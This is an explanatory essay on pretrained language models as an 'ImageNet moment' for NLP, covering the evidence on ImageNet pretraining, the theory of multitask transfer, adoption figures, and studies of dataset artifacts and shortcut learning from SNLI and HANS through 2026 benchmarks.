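A vision network learns to detect edges in its lowest layers, then patterns, then parts of objects and whole objects. Ruder compared word vectors to a vision network that starts with only its edge detectors and must learn everything else from labelled examples. Pretrained language models came with the higher layers already trained, and he concluded that every practitioner would use them in place of word vectors.

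The essay promises useful systems for tasks with few labelled examples and never mentions general AI. *Breakthroughs in transfer learning for natural language processing* (2018), a Cloudera Fast Forward Labs newsletter that quotes Ruder's title, brought the same message to businesses that August. The newsletter expressed excitement because raw text is often the largest source of data a business has, and because anyone could now adapt a free pretrained network instead of training one.

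### How much ImageNet had helped computer vision

Ruder's evidence on vision starts in 2012, when a deep neural network beat its nearest rival in the ImageNet competition by 41%. Researchers then found that networks trained on ImageNet were a better starting point for learning other datasets, sometimes with only one labelled example per category. They set records this way in detecting objects, estimating people's poses and recognizing actions in video. By 2018, Ruder wrote, people in the field considered it foolhardy not to pretrain on ImageNet.

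Four months later, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) challenged that belief in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*. They trained a standard object detector on COCO, a set of photographs, to draw a box around each object and name it. One version started from ImageNet weights and the other from random numbers. They made only two changes to get the random start to work. They trained for longer, and they kept the numbers inside the network in a steady range using a method that works with small batches of images.

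After 180,000 training steps, the detector pretrained on ImageNet had an average precision of 40.3, compared with 36.8 for the one trained from random weights. Average precision is a score out of 100 that rewards finding the right objects and placing the boxes accurately. After 540,000 steps, the pretrained detector scored 41.1 and the other scored 41.3. Earlier comparisons had stopped too soon to show the second detector catching up. They had also ignored the computation used in pretraining, which typically meant a hundred passes through 1.28 million ImageNet pictures.

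He and colleagues then cut the number of labelled COCO images. For these smaller sets, they chose training settings that suited the pretrained detector and used the same settings for the one that was not pretrained, which gave the pretrained detector an advantage.

| Labelled images | Random start | ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
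| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

Pretraining made no difference to final accuracy until the labelled set fell somewhere below 10,000 images. With 1,000 images, tuning the settings for the randomly initialized model raised its score only to 5.4. The pretrained model also kept its lead on PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with 15,000 training images but fewer objects in each, scoring 82.7 against 77.6 for the randomly initialized model. He and colleagues concluded that ImageNet pretraining was largely a "historical workaround" for a shortage of labelled data or computing power, though they expected it to remain useful for some time.

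So Ruder's account of vision was too strong. ImageNet pretraining saved time and helped where labels were scarce, but for at least one major task it did not raise the accuracy researchers could eventually reach. His conclusion about language is less affected, because scarce labels were the problem he wanted to solve.

The language results also held up better when labels were plentiful. GPT-1 lost about six points without pretraining even on MultiNLI, one of its largest datasets. Such comparisons call for caution because, as He and colleagues showed, a short training run can make a random start look worse than it is. But ELMo beat a baseline whose developers had trained it until it stopped improving.

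### Word prediction as the task for pretraining

Ruder's two conditions for a good pretraining task were more a working guess than a finding. He acknowledged that earlier studies had only partly explained why ImageNet transferred so well. In those studies, using fewer categories or fewer pictures per category lowered performance only slightly, and more data did not always help, which fits poorly with his condition that the dataset be large.

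Kaiming He and colleagues' results cast some doubt on the condition that a pretraining task be representative, because ImageNet had become the standard starting point for vision without representing all of its problems. ImageNet labels identify what is in a picture but not where it is, and pretraining helped least on tasks that depend on exact positions. In locating points on people's bodies, a model trained from a random start matched the pretrained one without extra training (65.6 against 65.5).

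Ruder considered several candidates for an "ImageNet for language", including SQuAD, SNLI and a translation dataset with 40 million pairs of English and French sentences. Researchers had also trained networks on millions of automatically produced grammatical analyses. Ruder thought all of these tasks had enough data or could get it, so the choice depended on which was most representative.

He preferred word prediction partly because the people who write questions and sentence pairs leave accidental clues to the answers. More important, he thought that predicting the next word draws on most of what other language tasks need. Experiments had already shown that language models track grammatical agreement across long distances, the nesting of phrases, and sentiment. They also did better on grammatical tasks than networks trained to reproduce a sentence or predict the sentences next to it, even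 with less training data.

Howard and Ruder's ULMFiT paper called language modelling "the ideal source task", but nobody had yet made a large systematic comparison of pretraining tasks. Wang, Hula and colleagues published one in December 2018, *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, which covered 19 tasks. Their main results supported language modelling, especially in combination with training on labelled tasks. But when they froze the network and built a task system on top, as ELMo's users did, networks with random weights were "worryingly strong" competitors, so some of the credit for a good score belongs to the task system. They also found that training BERT on another labelled task before the final one often made it worse. The evidence showed that language modelling was a strong choice, but not that it was ideal.

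Ruder described the three systems' results as "overwhelming empirical proof" that one pretrained language model could serve many tasks. He wrote that improvements such as ELMo's were often 10 to 20% over the previous best. The comparable figures in ELMo's own results are the percentages of its baseline systems' errors that it eliminated, and these are below 10% for three of the six tasks. His summary was generous, but the claim that one model could serve many tasks does not depend on it, because ELMo and GPT-1 had each set records across quite different kinds of task.

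### Each word as a separate task

Ruder wrote that researchers still poorly understood why learning to predict words should help a network classify film reviews. He looked for an answer in Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000).

A learning program picks a rule from some set of candidate rules, which theorists call its hypothesis space. If the set is too large, the program needs a great many examples to find a good rule. If it is too small, it may not contain one. Human experts usually design the set, and Baxter asked how a program could learn it instead. He assumed an environment of related tasks, with a probability distribution *Q* that determines how likely the program is to meet each one. The aim is to find a set of rules *H* that makes this quantity small:

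er(*H*) = average over tasks *P* drawn from *Q* of [ lowest error on *P* of any rule in *H* ]

One of Baxter's examples is handwriting recognition. A step that straightens a tilted character helps with every letter, so a program trained on many letters can find that step and use it for new ones. Baxter proved that if a program is trained on enough tasks, with enough examples of each, a set of rules that works on those tasks will on average work nearly as well on new tasks drawn from *Q*.

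Learning many tasks together also reduces the number of examples each one needs. When the tasks share features inside a neural network, the bound on examples per task grows in proportion to *a* + *b*/*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks, *a* reflects how many examples a task needs if the right features are already known, and *b* reflects how hard it is to find those features. Suppose *a* is 100 and *b* is 10,000. A single task then needs about 10,100 examples, while 100 tasks learned together need about 200 each, and 10,000 tasks need about 101 each.

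Baxter noted that people often treat what could be many tasks as one. Recognizing the members of a group can be treated as a single problem with a label for each person, or as a set of yes-or-no problems, one per face. Ruder applied this idea to ImageNet, treating each category as a task, and then to language models, treating each word as a task. Predicting whether the next word is "delicious" is one task, and predicting whether it is "gravity" is another. On this argument, a model with a vocabulary of 30,000 words learns 30,000 tasks at once, so its features should be useful for other tasks.

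The argument is weakest where it moves to other kinds of task, because Baxter's guarantee covers only new tasks from the same environment. After training on many faces, for example, the new task must involve another face. In an experiment he describes, a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 new ones. The closest equivalent for a language model would be predicting a word that was not in its training data. Deciding whether one sentence entails another is a different kind of problem, and the theorem applies to it only if *Q* produces such problems too. Ruder described all these tasks as belonging to "the realm of natural language", which assumes that *Q* does, or nearly does, and so assumes most of what needed explaining.

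The guarantee also applies only to the average across new tasks. If the average lowest error is 0.05, as many as a fifth of new tasks could have a lowest error of 0.25 or more. Ruder claimed only that a language model's features were "likely helpful" and called for more theory.

Zhao, Chen and Du (2022), in *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training*, also treated words as classes, but showed that the variety of the classes matters. In standard supervised learning, the bound on a model's avoidable error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of labelled examples. With pretraining it shrinks in proportion to 1/(*ν*√*n*), where *n* is the number of pretraining examples and *ν* measures how diverse the classes are. With 10,000 labelled examples and 100 million pretraining examples, and leaving out constants, the two bounds are 0.01 and 0.0001/*ν*. The pretraining bound is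 a hundred times smaller if *ν* is 1, but no smaller if *ν* is 0.01. A large vocabulary is therefore not enough by itself, because predicting the words also has to draw on many different features of the text.

### Where language differs from ImageNet

The comparison with ImageNet also hides three differences, all of which made word prediction more promising than image classification.

Language-model pretraining needs no labelled data, because the model learns to predict the next word and the text already contains it. For ImageNet, people had to collect and check over 14 million pictures. Ruder saw not needing labels as one of the method's biggest advantages, particularly for the more than 4,500 languages with over 1,000 speakers, most of which have no large labelled datasets.

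The supply of text also has no fixed limit. ImageNet is a dataset, while Ruder's "ImageNet for language" is a task that works with any amount of text. Vision researchers had tried to get beyond the size of ImageNet by training networks to predict the hashtags on social media pictures. Kaiming He and colleagues reported that 3,000 times as much pretraining data raised object-detection scores by only about 1.5 points. On that evidence, a reader who took the comparison with vision literally would have expected little from much larger language models. Later evidence from vision was more mixed. The survey *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) describes a significant improvement on COCO from pretraining on a different set of 300 million images.

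Howard and Ruder were more optimistic about language. They expected better language models and more varied text to improve results on other tasks. In August 2019, Ruder wrote in *The State of Transfer Learning in NLP* that the gains shrank as the amount of text became huge but showed no sign of a plateau.

ImageNet classifiers and language models differ most in their output. A classifier scores each category in a fixed list, and researchers normally discard that output layer when they move the network to a new task. A language model produces words, and the answers to most language tasks are also words. If a model gives "fromage" the highest probability after "The French word for cheese is", it has answered a translation question without a new output layer or any labelled examples. Pretraining such a model therefore does more than prepare it for a later task. Ruder came close to this point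 when he wrote that the new models could even perform zero-shot learning, but he spent only half a sentence on it before returning to fine-tuning.

### The limits Ruder stated

Ruder called word prediction "only a proxy to true language understanding" and doubted that one large model could capture everything that every task needs. Following the characters in a story, for instance, requires working out who each "he" and "she" refers to. He also wrote that most common sense is hard to learn from text alone and that systems would need information from elsewhere.

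Earlier in the same essay, though, Ruder wrote that the most accurate language models must incorporate "what could be considered world knowledge or common sense". This is compatible with a limit on how much common sense a network can learn from text, but it makes that limit an empirical question. If accurate prediction requires common sense, and prediction keeps improving as models and datasets grow, then either the models are acquiring some common sense or the improvement will stop. Ruder had only weak evidence that it would stop. The study he cited on common sense had tested word vectors, the older method that he expected language models to replace.

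He still held both views a year later, when he wrote in *The State of Transfer Learning in NLP* that predicting words requires knowing certain facts about the world and that there was "a lot of potential for scaling up". He also wrote that pretrained models were bad at difficult tests of common sense, had trouble generating coherent text, and could "still mostly be seen as 'rapid surface learners'". A reader could accept his whole case for transfer learning and still think larger models might go much further.

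### The forecast and the evidence on adoption

Ruder's most testable claim was that "in a year's time", or by July 2019, practitioners would very likely be downloading pretrained language models instead of word vectors.

Evidence from around the deadline mostly supports Ruder, although much of it comes from him. In the conference tutorial *Transfer Learning in Natural Language Processing* (June 2019), Ruder, Peters and colleagues still expected the methods to "become a common tool". By August, Ruder was calling pretrained language models "ubiquitous in NLP" and listed several free libraries and model collections that offered them for download. In *10 ML & NLP Research Highlights of 2019*, he credited the year's growth mainly to BERT. A review of the year in Towards Data Science (2019) also described a major shift from reusing word vectors to reusing whole models.

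Ruder's forecast came true for researchers almost on time, through a model that did not exist when he wrote. These accounts don't show whether it came true for practitioners in general, because none includes figures on what people were downloading in July 2019.

BERT and its relatives have lasted much longer than most software. Weller and colleagues report that the smaller BERT had 90 million downloads in March 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing pretrained models. Developers still update the design. In December 2024, a team including Jeremy Howard released ModernBERT, a new model of the same type.

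More recently, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman (2026) examined the site's 3,000 most downloaded models on July 9, 2026. Only one of the top ten was a text generator. Most of the others were compact models that classify text, rank search results or turn sentences into vectors. The most downloaded, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 255 million downloads in 30 days. It is a small BERT variant that turns a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that a program can use to find sentences with similar meanings. Many users take its vectors without training the model further, which is closer to how people used word2vec and ELMo than to the fine-tuning Ruder had in mind.

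Fine-tuning is also common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, found that 21% of downloads went to models made by fine-tuning an existing model on labelled data. Another 16% went to models made by continuing an existing model's pretraining, much as ULMFiT's second stage did.

These numbers do not measure how many people use a model or how much they use it. Friedman points out that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, that many of these requests come from automated programs, and that a company may download a model once and run it billions of times. The counts also leave out the large commercial models that people reach through websites and programming interfaces. The counts show that the kind of reuse Ruder predicted is still widespread eight years later, but not whether it is more common than questioning a general-purpose model directly.

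## Dataset artifacts and whether the scores meant understanding

Ruder preferred word prediction to labelled datasets partly because the people who write test items leave accidental clues to the answers. Researchers call these clues dataset artifacts, and they found them in several of the benchmarks on which the 2018 systems set records. The artifacts were a bigger problem for the view that word prediction was a step toward general AI than for the view that it was better transfer learning. The first view required high scores on inference tests to come from something like inference. A company that sorts customer emails, by contrast, needs an accurate classifier and may not care how it works as long as new emails resemble the old ones.

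People in this debate often ran three claims together:

- A dataset contains giveaways.
- A particular model uses them.
- The model lacks the skill that the test was meant to measure.

A researcher can show that a dataset contains giveaways by deleting half of every item and training a classifier that still beats chance on what remains. Showing that a model uses the giveaways takes a separate test, in which the researcher changes or removes them and checks whether the model's answers change. Showing that a model cannot do inference is much harder, because it may be capable of inference and still rely on a shortcut that always worked on its training examples.

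### How a hypothesis gives away its label

SNLI's giveaways come from the way workers wrote its hypotheses. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give the example of a photo caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. From this caption, workers produced:

- a true sentence (entailment): "There are at least three people on a loading dock."
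- a possible sentence (neutral), which says that the woman is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family"
- a false sentence (contradiction): "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

A reader who reasons about the last sentence has to notice that selling involves taking money. A classifier can reach the same answer without the caption, because workers who needed a false sentence often negated something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "not" appears in 1,000 training hypotheses, of which 700 are contradictions, 200 are neutral and 100 are entailments. Then

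P(contradiction | "not") = 700 / 1,000 = 0.70

Without the clue, the probability would be about 0.33, since the three labels are almost equally common. A program that only counts words will correctly answer "contradiction". The other two sentences also contain clues. "At least" suggests entailment, because workers often made a true sentence by replacing an exact number with a vaguer one. "To help provide for her family" suggests neutral, because adding a motive is an easy way to write something plausible that the caption leaves open.

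Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using their words and word pairs but ignoring the order. It got 67.0% of SNLI's test items right, and 53.9% of MultiNLI's when the test items came from the same kinds of text as the training data. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 34% and 35%. Negation explained only part of this. None of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction appeared in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions. Length helped too, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral. Some clues may have come from the instructions. The sample entailment that workers saw was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became typical of entailments.

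Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran a similar test on ten datasets that same spring in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them but no better on the other four, so giveaways were widespread but not universal. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. On one dataset that researchers had converted automatically from another task, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system with access to both sentences scored 80.6%. Poliak and colleagues also noted that a hypothesis can be implausible on its own. A system that rejects it for that reason is using knowledge of the world, which is a better basis for an answer than a worker's writing habits.

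These experiments show that the datasets contain giveaways. To find out whether leading systems used them, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three systems scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The researchers concluded that such systems rely heavily on artifacts and that the field had overestimated its progress.

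The same numbers are also evidence that artifacts don't explain everything. A system that used only the clues available to the simple classifier would have done very badly on the hard items, because that classifier got all of them wrong. A score of 72.7% must come from something else, most likely comparing the hypothesis with the premise. That comparison could be shallow, such as checking how many words the two sentences share.

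### Matching words in reading comprehension

SQuAD was much harder than some other benchmarks to answer without the real passage or question. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) gave existing systems either random questions or random passages. On some benchmarks, this made little difference to the scores. In a test built from children's books, one system filled in missing verbs more accurately without the passage (55.7%) than with it (52.5%). But on SQuAD, a system that normally scored 79.1 fell to 4.0 without the real passage and 14.8 without the real question. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD unusually carefully designed.

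Needing both the question and the passage is still compatible with a shortcut, as Jia and Liang had shown in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). They added a distracting sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage, which they made in four steps:

1. A program changes key words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
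2. It picks a fake answer of roughly the right type, here "Central Park".
3. It combines them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Paid workers fix the grammar and discard any sentence that conflicts with the real answer.

Jia and Liang's program tries each approved version of an added sentence on a system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. In one passage, John Elway is the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. After they added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a leading system changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

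Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, mainly because choosing the worst of several attempts also picks up people's ordinary mistakes. On a version with one randomly chosen distractor, which allows a fairer comparison, people lost 3.4 points, while the systems' average fell by almost 29 points to 46.6. This is good evidence that the systems looked for a sentence resembling the question without reliably checking that it gave the answer. However, all sixteen systems came before ELMo, GPT-1 and BERT.

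### Word meanings and word order

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, May 2018) introduced a test that provided the first direct comparison with one of the new systems. Each item paired a premise from SNLI's training data with a copy in which a single word or short phrase had been changed. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", which counts as a contradiction. People scored 94.1% on these items, better than on SNLI itself. Three neural systems trained on SNLI scored 84.7% to 87.9% on the original test and 51.9% to 65.6% on the new one.

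The systems' accuracy depended mostly on whether the word pairs had appeared in their training data. One system, ESIM, was right 40.2% of the time when no contradiction in its training data paired the two words, 70.6% when one to four did, and 98.5% when a hundred or more did. KIM, a system that looks up relations between words in the hand-built database WordNet, scored 83.5%.

In June 2018, OpenAI reported that GPT-1 scored 83.75% on the same test without WordNet. Pretraining had apparently taught it much of what earlier systems needed a database or repeated labelled examples to learn. But about 87% of the items are contradictions, so a system that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten both GPT-1 and KIM. Some of GPT-1's gain could therefore come from a greater tendency to give that answer. OpenAI listed "still brittle generalization" among GPT-1's drawbacks and described the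 result only as an indication of progress.

BERT did much worse on a test of word order. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems trained on MultiNLI had learned to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. The training data encouraged this rule. Among pairs with complete word overlap, 2,158 supported it and 261 contradicted it, so it was right 89% of the time. They created a test set called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs, to separate three versions of the rule from real inference:

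| Shortcut: the premise entails | Pair on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." |
| any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." |

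Half of the pairs are real entailments and half are not, so guessing would score 50% on each half. BERT, which scored about 84% on MultiNLI, was nearly perfect on the entailments and far below 50% on the rest. It accepted "The lawyer called the judge" as following from "The judge called the lawyer" every time. On sentences that began with "if", it correctly rejected the clause after "if" 49% of the time, but never rejected the other clause. A system that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time, so one that is wrong almost every time must be following a rule.

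McCoy and colleagues attributed BERT's failure on HANS largely to training data that did too little to make the model use what it had already learned, and did not conclude that it was incapable of the task. Earlier work had found that BERT distinguished subjects from objects well enough to choose the right verb form. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI, an increase of about 8%, and trained BERT again, it did very well on HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

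Their next experiment, which left some sentence types out of the added training data, only partly supported that explanation. BERT did well on some of the missing types, including sentences that open with words such as "certainly" and "probably", but it scored 0% on passive sentences that were entailments. The extra training had removed one shortcut, but it had also included many passives that were not entailments, and BERT had probably learned a new shortcut of rejecting all passives.

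### BERT on arguments and everyday events

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) questioned BERT's score on a small dataset of arguments. Each item contains a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and the system has to choose the assumption that connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao found this suspicious because the items require knowledge that the dataset does not supply.

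Niven and Kao measured each possible clue in two ways. *Coverage* is the share of items in which the clue word appears in only one of the two assumptions. *Productivity* is how often choosing that assumption gives the right answer. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity 61%. In 1,000 items, the word would appear in only one assumption in 640, and choosing that assumption would be right in about 390 of those. On the test items, its productivity was only 52%, so BERT could not have reached 77% accuracy from "not" alone. They also found weaker clues in words such as "is", "do" and "are", and BERT may have combined many of them.

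When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71%. They then made a mirrored copy of each item. In the copy of the Google item, the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the reason stays the same and the other assumption becomes correct. Each clue word now appeared with the right answer in one version and the wrong answer in the other, so clues in the assumptions alone were useless. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its median was about 50%. They concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension".

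The mirrored test strongly supports their conclusion about this fine-tuned model, but their explanation of the six points between 71% and 77% is less convincing. They added up the gains from supplying the reason and the claim separately, but used the best of 20 runs in each case. The median fell from 67.5% to 57.4% when they supplied the reason. The training set also had only 1,210 items, and the clues helped predict the answers in it. The experiment therefore doesn't show what BERT could have learned from a larger dataset without those clues.

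*SWAG* (2018), a larger test of common sense, was designed from the start to avoid giveaways. Each question describes an event and offers four continuations, one real and three written by a language model. Its developers repeatedly trained classifiers to spot the machine-written endings and replaced the ones that were easy to spot, a procedure called adversarial filtering. When the test was released in August 2018, the best system, which used ELMo, scored 59.2%, compared with 88% for five people voting together. BERT exceeded 86% about two months later.

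Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how BERT, pretrained on books and Wikipedia, had learned so quickly to complete video captions in the SWAG benchmark. Trained and tested without the event descriptions, BERT still scored 74.8%, down from 86.7%. When they restored the descriptions but scrambled the words of every ending, its score was less than ten points below the original. With no descriptions and scrambled endings, it scored 60.4%, where guessing would give 25%. SWAG's filters were too weak to detect the style of the old language model that wrote the false endings, but BERT could detect it.

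Zellers and colleagues then repeated the filtering, using GPT-1 to write false endings and BERT to detect them, and added passages from the how-to site WikiHow. One false ending in the resulting dataset, HellaSwag, is that drivers should stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. People scored 95.6% on the dataset, BERT 47.3% and GPT-1 41.7%. Zellers and colleagues described models like BERT as "rapid surface learners", the phrase that Ruder repeated that August.

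HellaSwag's developers kept the false endings that BERT often misclassified, so BERT's low score on the dataset is not a simple measure of its common sense. Their experiments on the original SWAG are better evidence because they did not require selecting items against BERT. They show that BERT could get most of its accuracy from the style and vocabulary of the endings.

### From shortcuts to "no real understanding"

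Many writers drew a general conclusion from these studies. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. A high score is evidence of understanding only if a system without understanding could not achieve it.
2. On several important benchmarks, systems that never see the premise or the context score far above chance.
3. When researchers remove or reverse the giveaways, the scores of leading systems fall sharply, sometimes to chance or below.
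4. Giveaways therefore explain the high scores.
5. The systems therefore do not understand language.

The first premise is reasonable, and it explains why the findings caused such concern. Poliak and colleagues quote Yoav Goldberg's 2017 remark that "solving [NLI] perfectly entails human level understanding of language". If a word counter could get two-thirds of SNLI right, progress on SNLI was a poor measure of progress toward that goal. The second premise is true of SNLI, MultiNLI and SWAG, though not of SQuAD, and it concerns only the datasets. A classifier trained on hypotheses alone shows how well a system can do using just the clues, but a system that receives both sentences may work differently.

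The evidence for the third premise is good but uneven. By the end of 2018, researchers had shown it mostly for systems that were not pretrained language models. The damaging results for BERT, on HANS, the argument dataset and HellaSwag, appeared between February and July 2019. Someone who dismissed GPT-1 or BERT in 2018 as a collection of shortcuts was extrapolating from older systems, and the one published comparison, GPT-1's score on the Glockner test, was slight evidence against that view.

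How well the fourth step works depends on the dataset. Giveaways explain nearly all of BERT's success on the argument task but only part of the success on SNLI, where a good system still got 72.7% of the hard items right.

The fifth step also depends on the premise that a system with the skill would use it whenever a shortcut failed. BERT's retraining on HANS-like pairs is evidence against this. Before the retraining, BERT already represented the distinction between subjects and objects but did not apply it to inference. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to lower its error on the training examples, and a shortcut that is right 89% of the time achieves most of that reduction.

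A defender of the argument could reply that understanding a sentence includes using its meaning when it matters. The people who took the HANS test had no special training either. Linguists scored 97%, and paid online workers scored 76%, with about the same accuracy whether or not the shortcut gave the right answer. The reply is fair about BERT as people used it in 2019, but it supports a claim about reliability, which is narrower than the claim that the model had learned nothing about meaning.

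### Bowman's reply and what critics can answer

Samuel Bowman helped build SNLI, MultiNLI and GLUE, and he also helped expose the artifacts in SNLI. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that the field had since overcorrected. He objected that researchers kept citing the original experiments as facts about current systems after the systems had changed, though he did not dispute the experiments themselves.

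His main example was Jia and Liang's distractor test. Highly cited papers from 2020 used it to support statements about "current deep learning systems", although none of the sixteen systems in it had modern pretraining. Later F1 scores on the same test were much higher:

| System | SQuAD | Worst-case distractor | One random distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (2017) | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT, smaller version (2018) | 87 | 64 | 72 |
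| XLNet, smaller version (2019) | 89 | 69 | 77 |

With a random distractor, scores rose from 50 points below perfect to 23 points below in two years. Bowman's second example is a common-sense test that requires working out what a pronoun refers to. BERT scored slightly below chance on it, while DeBERTa, a later model with nearly the same design, scored 96%. Yet researchers continued to study BERT. In a random sample of ten papers on the analysis of pretrained models from a 2021 conference, none examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. A reader of that literature would compare the successes of new systems with failures found in older ones.

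Bowman also objected to how people read scores on adversarially collected tests, which consist of items that a particular model gets wrong. If a model makes any mistakes, someone can build a test on which it scores zero. The same could be done for a careful person, since careful people sometimes disagree with the majority label. Bowman concluded that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". This objection applies fairly well to HellaSwag but much less to HANS, whose developers generated items from fixed templates rather than by searching for BERT's mistakes.

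*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) supports part of his case. It found that pretraining helps a model learn from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut, such as MultiNLI's 261 exceptions to the word-overlap rule. Larger models and more pretraining data improved robustness further, especially when exceptions were scarce. If a lack of understanding were built into the method, there would be no obvious reason for these failures to become less common as the models grew.

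But critics can also cite the same study. It reports that models "do not extrapolate to unseen patterns", so their improvement was limited by which exceptions the training data happened to cover. BERT's 0% on unfamiliar passives fits that description. A single random distractor also still lowered XLNet's score by 12 points, compared with 3.4 for people. Better scores are therefore compatible with a system having learned more shortcuts.

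Niven and Kao add that a higher score may mean only that a stronger model has found subtler clues that nobody else had noticed. This clearly happened with SWAG, whose developers filtered out the clues that ordinary classifiers could detect in 2018. BERT's rapid success came largely from the clues that remained. Critics can therefore ask for results on new items, with the known clues removed, before they accept that a higher score reflects a better grasp of language.

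Some critics rely on a different argument, which no benchmark could settle. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects language to something outside it. Bowman accepts this for that definition of meaning, but points out that it can't be used to predict how well a system will translate, answer questions or draw inferences from text. Researchers who cited Bender and Koller as evidence that particular models were exploiting biased data mistook a point about definitions for an experimental finding.

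### Shortcuts in the models of 2026

Researchers still find superficial features that reveal the answers in new datasets. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) examines such features in benchmarks of language models' truthfulness. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) adapts the hypothesis-only test to a widely used fake-news collection, including a version that gives a classifier only the metadata. In fact-checking, *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) examines shortcuts that arise from how developers construct evidence for the label "not enough information". These papers are more about the quality of the tests than the abilities of the models.

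The most direct evidence about recent models comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who gave eight large language models damaged versions of old benchmarks. In one version they removed all the nouns. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" would become "A is not taking for any of her", which leaves a reader little to work with but keeps the negation. They measured how much of a model's advantage over chance survived:

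*R* = 100 × (damaged score − chance) / (intact score − chance)

One open model, OLMo 3 32B, scored 89.3% on intact MultiNLI, where chance is 33.3%. With the nouns removed, it still scored about 72.5%, keeping 70% of its advantage over chance (*R* = 70). The seven models that answered without reasoning first kept between 36% and 70% of their advantage on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a benchmark whose writers had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models.

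Models might have done well on damaged MultiNLI items because they had memorized the originals during pretraining. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new items from text that appeared after September 1, 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid the best-known clues, and volunteers checked the labels. The share of the models' advantage that survived was:

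| Damage to the new items | MultiNLI style | Without the known clues |
|---|---|---|
| All nouns removed | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Keeping only nouns and verbs deletes "not", "never" and similar words, so the bamboo-stick sentence would become "woman is taking money sticks" and lose its clue. In every model tested both ways, the MultiNLI-style items were more robust when the clue words were kept and less robust when they were deleted. Since the models could not have memorized these items, they probably used the same kinds of clues that Gururangan and colleagues found in 2018.

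All eight models also scored between 93% and 98% on intact new items written to avoid those clues. So these models use such clues, but they can usually draw the right inference when the familiar ones are missing. The artifact studies of 2018 and 2019 had shown that earlier systems used such clues, and many readers concluded that a system that used them could not also infer correctly without them.

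The high scores are limited evidence. There were only 148 of these items, they were easier than MultiNLI, and a single volunteer checked most of them. The instructions ruled out clues within the hypothesis, but word overlap between the two sentences could still have helped the models. The eight models did not include the leading late-2026 systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and only one, Grok 4.7, reasoned before answering. With nouns removed, Grok kept about as much of its advantage on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%), unlike the other models. This might suggest that reasoning reduces dependence on clues. On the new MultiNLI-style items, however, Grok lost 23 points less on those that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the rest, so it still benefited from clues when they were present.

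## What the 2018 results showed about scale, and what larger models did next

The GPT-1 and BERT papers each reported a few experiments on whether more training or a bigger network would help. These were engineering details to readers who saw the 2018 results as better transfer learning, but they mattered more than the leaderboard scores to anyone who saw a path to general AI, because those readers expected to get there by building larger models.

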